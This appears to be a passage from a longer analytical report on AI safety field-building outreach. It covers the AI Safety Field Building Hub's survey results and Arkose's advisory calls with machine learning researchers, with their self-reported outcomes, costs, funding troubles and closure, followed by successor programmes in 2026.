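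### How many people the survey put off

In the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates reported that 8 of the 28 participants seemed highly or fairly interested in AI alignment after the survey, and 2 seemed "actively aggravated". Gates called this ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before going further.

The four-to-one ratio includes six people who were only fairly interested. Two seemed highly interested, and two were aggravated. An outreach programme intended to produce a few new alignment researchers depends mostly on the highly interested group.

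This is one of the few attempts to count people annoyed by AI safety outreach, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Two in 28 is 7%, and the true rate among similar participants could plausibly be between about 1% and 24%. Gates noted that the figure might instead be 3 in 30. The count probably leaves out anyone who got irritated and quit early, which would make the rate too low. But five hours of reading that included several unpopular pieces may irritate people more than a short conversation would.

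The figures describe how people seemed at the end, so they don't distinguish people who became interested or annoyed because of the survey from people who already were. It is also unclear how long the annoyance lasted. Even so, the result supports Gates' early caution about outreach to researchers.

### Closure and the plan for Arkose

Gates wrote that they would probably have started to expand the surveys if the pilot had gone better and the funding had remained. The loss of FTX funding was therefore only part of the reason the Hub stopped growing.

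Gates had promised to take on projects suggested by others but "basically failed". They usually preferred their own ideas, were busy with existing work, and had few people they were happy to give a large project to. They matched only one or two suggestions with someone ready to carry them out. Gates also failed to mentor newcomers, because they found hiring, evaluating and training people stressful and preferred to work with a few people whose skills and views were close to their own. They had been trying to make the work more sustainable before FTX collapsed.

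The plan to train others for one-to-one conversations also made little progress. Gates, an introvert, found interviewing tiring and had a couple of promising candidates to take over, but nothing was firmly under way when the Hub closed. Gates therefore never tested whether less senior people could do this outreach well, which had been one of the main things to learn from the Hub.

Gates did not carry out a formal impact assessment either, saying that they were "too lazy to do one or figure out how". They wanted to measure how many people became interested enough to do alignment research and would not have done so otherwise. Instead, they offered the survey counts and follow-up figures from interviews conducted before the Hub existed.

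Gates planned to return with a narrower organisation if they could raise more money. It would probably be called Arkose, after a type of rock, leaving the more ambitious name for others to use. It would have a small team and focus on surveys, and perhaps interviews, for machine learning researchers, without openly calling for projects or offering mentoring. Gates wanted to redesign the survey and later adapt it for China. They also wanted more structured and technical interviews, which might be less tiring to conduct, and better advice on what researchers in each subfield should read next.

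Gates planned to apply to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and probably to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds AI safety work, and expected to take a break of two to five months while waiting for an answer. Their best guess was that they would want to come back, but they said this would depend largely on how easily they could get funding and how long it would last.

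## Arkose's calls, results and closure, 2023 to 2025

Gates found a new funder within months of closing the Hub. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a $683,000 grant for Arkose. Each of the six evaluators in that round assigned a value to funding each application, and an algorithm then allocated money by following each evaluator's valuations in turn. The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grant doesn't show that the six as a group thought highly of Arkose.

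Arkose mainly offered free one-to-one advice instead of the surveys Gates had planned, and held its first calls in December 2023. Gates held calls while Zach Thomas and Audra Zook ran operations. In early 2024 Gates advertised for a full-time specialist to speak with researchers, on a nine-month contract at $75,000 to $95,000 a year.

In August 2024 Arkose announced that Victoria Brook was taking over as executive director. Gates stayed on as president in an advisory role and became Head of Community at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Arkose describes Brook in *Victoria Brook* as having written research guides, led AI safety courses and worked in operations at small organisations. Gates said it had been hard to find anyone as skilled to lead the outreach.

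### From email to call

Most people who had a call with Arkose first heard from it by email. Staff kept a database of people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, picked out those they thought most likely to benefit from a call, and emailed between 200 and 500 of them each week. They tailored the emails only broadly, for example by whether the person worked in a university or in industry. About 2.3% responded. Under 5% had replied to Gates' interview invitations in 2022, which offered payment.

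At that rate, Arkose would have received roughly 5 to 12 replies to each week's emails. But it held only 179 calls with people it had emailed, or two to three a week over about 18 months. Either many people who replied never had a call, or Arkose sent emails at that pace for only part of the period.

The other 132 callers came through the website or through referrals from organisations such as MATS and 80,000 Hours, and they generally knew more about AI safety. Based on staff judgements after each call, Arkose reported that 46% of the people who came through email had no prior knowledge of AI safety and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Email therefore reached many researchers who would probably never have applied to a safety programme. Arkose had location data for 56% of its calls, and 90% of those were with people in the United States, the United Kingdom or Europe. The remaining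 17 included calls to China, Korea and Singapore.

Arkose called its audience mid-career, but Gates's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* included PhD students from the start. Arkose's headline results therefore combine professors who can redirect a lab with students whose advisers may choose their topics. This mix matters a great deal if a professor's time is worth far more than a student's, as the Center for AI Safety assumed.

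### What happened on a call

Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, ranging from 10 to 79, and 96% of people had only one. With a newcomer, the adviser first explained why someone might worry about large-scale risks from AI, then discussed technical safety research close to the person's field, and finally ways to get involved. With someone already interested, the adviser gave feedback on their plans and recommended specific next steps, based on what Arkose knew about safety organisations' needs.

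Most of the researchers Arkose emailed already had stable jobs, and an offer of career coaching did not always suit them, especially if they were academics. When asked about its pitch, Arkose said it often helped to stress the "simple legitimacy" of AI safety as a serious field that funders support and whose papers appear at leading conferences. With professors, the adviser often went through grants that were open at the time.

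This pitch fit the lessons of Gates' interviews. But a professor attracted mainly by grants and publications may relabel an existing project as AI safety, as Hobbhahn had seen academics do. A call can't prevent that, and the relabeling would count as a success in a survey that measures only "involvement" in AI safety.

### Support after the call

After the call, people could set goals for their next steps, and Arkose would check on their progress. Of the 311 callers, 114 (37%) set goals. Setting goals is a better sign of interest than a compliment at the end of a call, because it commits the person to another conversation. Arkose also kept a list of 41 AI safety experts and introduced callers to them when their research interests clearly matched. Arkose did not say how many people met their goals or how many introductions it made.

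Researchers could also use Arkose's public resources without a call. These included a list of jobs, grants and sources of computing power, and a database of researchers interested in AI safety. For instance, a PhD student could search the database for a professor hiring postdoctoral researchers.

Arkose's *AI Safety Papers* starts with four overviews of the risks and then groups technical papers by problem. One group covers tests for dangerous capabilities, another covers methods for supervising models that outperform their supervisors, and a third covers the possibility that a model might behave well in training and pursue other goals once in use. Arkose also recommends Steinhardt's posts and Bowman's essay on the page, both popular in the Hub's reading survey, but most of the list is research papers.

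### What callers reported

Arkose asked everyone for feedback straight after their first call. At closure, it reported that 52% had replied and that 78% of those, or about 126 of 162 people, said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The share among all 311 callers would be 41% if the call had no effect on anyone who didn't reply, and 78% if non-respondents felt the same as respondents. The true share is probably between these, since people who found a call useful have more reason to fill in a form about it.

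By its mid-2024 update, Arkose had held 161 calls and received 86 replies. The numbers of people below are calculated from the update's percentages.

| Expected effect of the call | People | Share of the 86 replies | Share of all 161 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 53 | 61.6% | 33% |
| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 12 | 13.9% | 7% |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3 | 3.5% | 2% |
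| No acceleration reported | 18 | 21% | 11% |
| No reply | 75 | n/a | 47% |

Most of the reported accelerations were therefore small. If the 53 people in the first group each gained a month and a half, the middle of the range, and the 12 in the second each gained seven and a half months, the first group would gain about 80 months in total and the second about 90. Those 12 people would account for more than half of the time gained, even before counting the three who expected a change of trajectory. The headline figure of 79% doesn't reflect this, because it counts someone who expects to start a week earlier the same as someone who expects to change career.

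Arkose's *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)* (2024), a job advertisement from that autumn, updates the figures to 188 calls and 99 replies. The proportions had barely changed, and the number of people reporting a significant change of trajectory was still three.

The later results also bear on whether someone other than Gates could do this work well, which the Hub had left open. Subtracting the mid-2024 figures from the final ones leaves about 76 replies, of which about 58 reported acceleration, or roughly three quarters, close to the earlier 79%. Some of the earlier calls may have been Brook's, so this isn't a clean comparison between the two, but callers' ratings did not fall noticeably after Gates left.

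### A forecast, not an outcome

All these figures are predictions. Arkose asked people how much they thought the call "will change their involvement in AI safety work", and they answered before they had time to do any. They had also just spent half an hour with a friendly adviser. In Gates' interviews, stated interest had not predicted later action, though the evidence for this was weak.

The question is especially hard for newcomers. A person can say that a call brought their work forward by three months only if they have some idea of when they would otherwise have started. Someone who was already applying for safety jobs can make a reasonable guess, but someone who first heard of AI safety during the call might never have started without it, or might still never start. Neither case is easy to express in months.

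Arkose did not report acceleration separately for people it emailed and people who came through other routes. A caller referred by MATS might easily report that Arkose's advice had saved them two months of searching. Such help would be useful, but it would not show that cold emails can bring established researchers into the field, which was the more ambitious part of Arkose's work.

Arkose sent callers another short form after six months, which should have provided better evidence because by then people could report what they had done. It published the answers as a chart, without giving the figures or the response rate in the accompanying text. In its May 2025 appeal, Arkose described the results only as "a variety of concrete actions". These could range from reading a paper to taking a new job, and some callers would have acted without Arkose's help.

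When Arkose closed, a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes or relevant publications. Arkose replied that it was being cautious about data privacy, which made it hard to share specific successes publicly. It had earlier offered to show potential donors summaries of calls with particularly high or low impact. Privacy is a good reason not to name a professor who is quietly considering a change of direction, but it is a weaker reason not to publish totals, since a count of how many researchers wrote a safety paper after a call would not identify anyone.

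Ten testimonials on Arkose's website are the closest thing to published individual cases. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, had realised that his research vision closely resembled that of the alignment community. Gates helped him navigate the community and its funding over a few calls and emails, and he wrote that the later impact had been "immense". Hannes Whittingham, a machine learning scientist, already planned to move into AI safety and came away with a series of steps for doing so. Christian Schroeder de Witt, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, was already doing safety research and credited Gates with introducing him to key people on a visit to Berkeley.

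None of the ten describes a call that first got them interested in AI safety. Arkose chose which testimonials to display, so they can't show what a typical call achieved. They do suggest that the calls helped most by saving time for people who had already decided to get involved.

### The search for money

Arkose was short of long-term funding well before it closed. When it advertised for an operations lead in autumn 2024, it offered an initial contract of three months and was still trying to secure money for 2025.

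On 1 May 2025 Arkose appealed publicly for $200,000. Together with its remaining money, this would fund it for a year at its current size and pay for another 300 to 800 calls. Several funders had told Arkose that it fell just short of their bar. At a reader's suggestion, Arkose also posted the appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site that would refund donors if the project did not reach its minimum. One person there expressed interest in pledging $8,000 if Arkose got near the target.

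The promised number of calls was ambitious. Arkose had held 311 calls in about 18 months, or roughly 200 a year. With the same staff, it would have to work 50% faster to reach even the low end of the range and four times as fast to reach the high end.

The cost of the earlier calls is uncertain because Arkose published no accounts with its results. If it spent the whole $683,000 and had no other income, the calls cost about $2,200 each, or about $5,400 for each person who reported acceleration. These figures include the costs of the public lists and of setting up the organisation, so another year of calls would have been cheaper. The new money alone came to $250 to $670 per call, not counting whatever Arkose still had in the bank. The Center for AI Safety's NeurIPS workshop cost about $200 per person. To justify the higher cost of the calls, a funder would have to believe that a private conversation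 did much more for a researcher than a day at a workshop, and Arkose's published evidence could not establish that.

Arkose announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and several minor ones. Its staff didn't try to redesign the programme to suit funders because they had little time left and almost no feedback to guide them. Brook guessed that funders feared poor outreach would put senior people off, though she expected that several factors played a part.

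No funder seems to have explained its decision publicly. Arkose does not appear among the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended later in 2023, in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) or in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The lists leave out unsuccessful applicants, but they show that money was available for related work. In 2024 the fund recommended $639,000 for MATS and $383,000 for FAR.AI. Funders with money to spend chose other projects over Arkose, whereas the Hub had lost its funding in a sudden collapse.

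One reader of the closing announcement thought no other organisation filled Arkose's niche and that its data suggested it was doing a good job. The reader accepted that funders have good reasons for not discussing every rejection, but wished more were known about this one, since that could have helped other people considering similar outreach. Brook still thought the right team could do valuable work of this kind, and offered to talk to anyone who wanted to try.

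### After Arkose

A copy of Arkose's website, with its lists of papers and opportunities, is still available on a site in Brook's name. Gates later became Head of Content at FAR.AI. According to *Vael Gates*, a profile on FAR.AI's website, Gates led the programme of talks for its events and helped develop specialised workshops.

In January 2026 Gates founded Humans in Control, a grassroots group that wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 US presidential election. Its long-term goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Humans in Control (2026) sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle to safeguards, so Gates moved from persuading researchers one at a time to organising the public. On 10 August 2026 Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign group 350.org, took over as executive director because he had much more experience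 of building such organisations. Gates stayed to support the group while looking for a better-suited role.

Several programmes for experienced people were running by 2026, but most had a different audience from Arkose's. Successif's *Career Transition Strategies* was an online workshop for professionals with at least five years' experience who wanted to move into AI safety. LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* offered meetups and joint working sessions to mid-career organisers and managers, on the grounds that the field needed more than technical talent to grow.

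The Lateral Workshop, scheduled for 11 to 13 September 2026 in Berkeley, was also mainly for people with skills outside research, such as running a large team, cybersecurity or law. Its organisers thought researchers already had a fairly clear series of courses and fellowships, while other professionals had few obvious steps after an introductory course. They offered talks and individual meetings, paid for travel and accommodation, and planned to follow up with participants afterwards.

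Jacob writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that more than 700 people applied, and that the organisers rejected most of them even after expanding the workshop. The most common weakness was a poor grasp of the field's priorities. Plenty of experienced people evidently want to work in AI safety, and a programme can find them without sending thousands of emails. But Lateral asked applicants to already have a working knowledge of AI safety, which would have excluded nearly half of the researchers Arkose reached by email.

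FAR.AI and a local partner announced the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* for 28 September 2026, with an intended audience closer to Arkose's original one. It was planned to bring professors, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere together with AI safety experts. Attendance was by invitation, although others could apply. Such an event lets academics hear about safety research from their peers, as Chan had recommended, but it is less likely to reach someone who has never heard of the field and has no colleague to suggest their name.

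*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends that Lateral, if it runs again, should seek out promising people instead of waiting for applications. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers researched champion debaters, invited the ones they wanted and introduced them to AI safety. Arkose had also approached people who weren't looking for it, but it chose them from conference author lists and sent nearly the same email to hundreds each week. Praxis put more effort into choosing each guest, which is practical for a single event but would be slow for a programme meant to reach hundreds of researchers a year.
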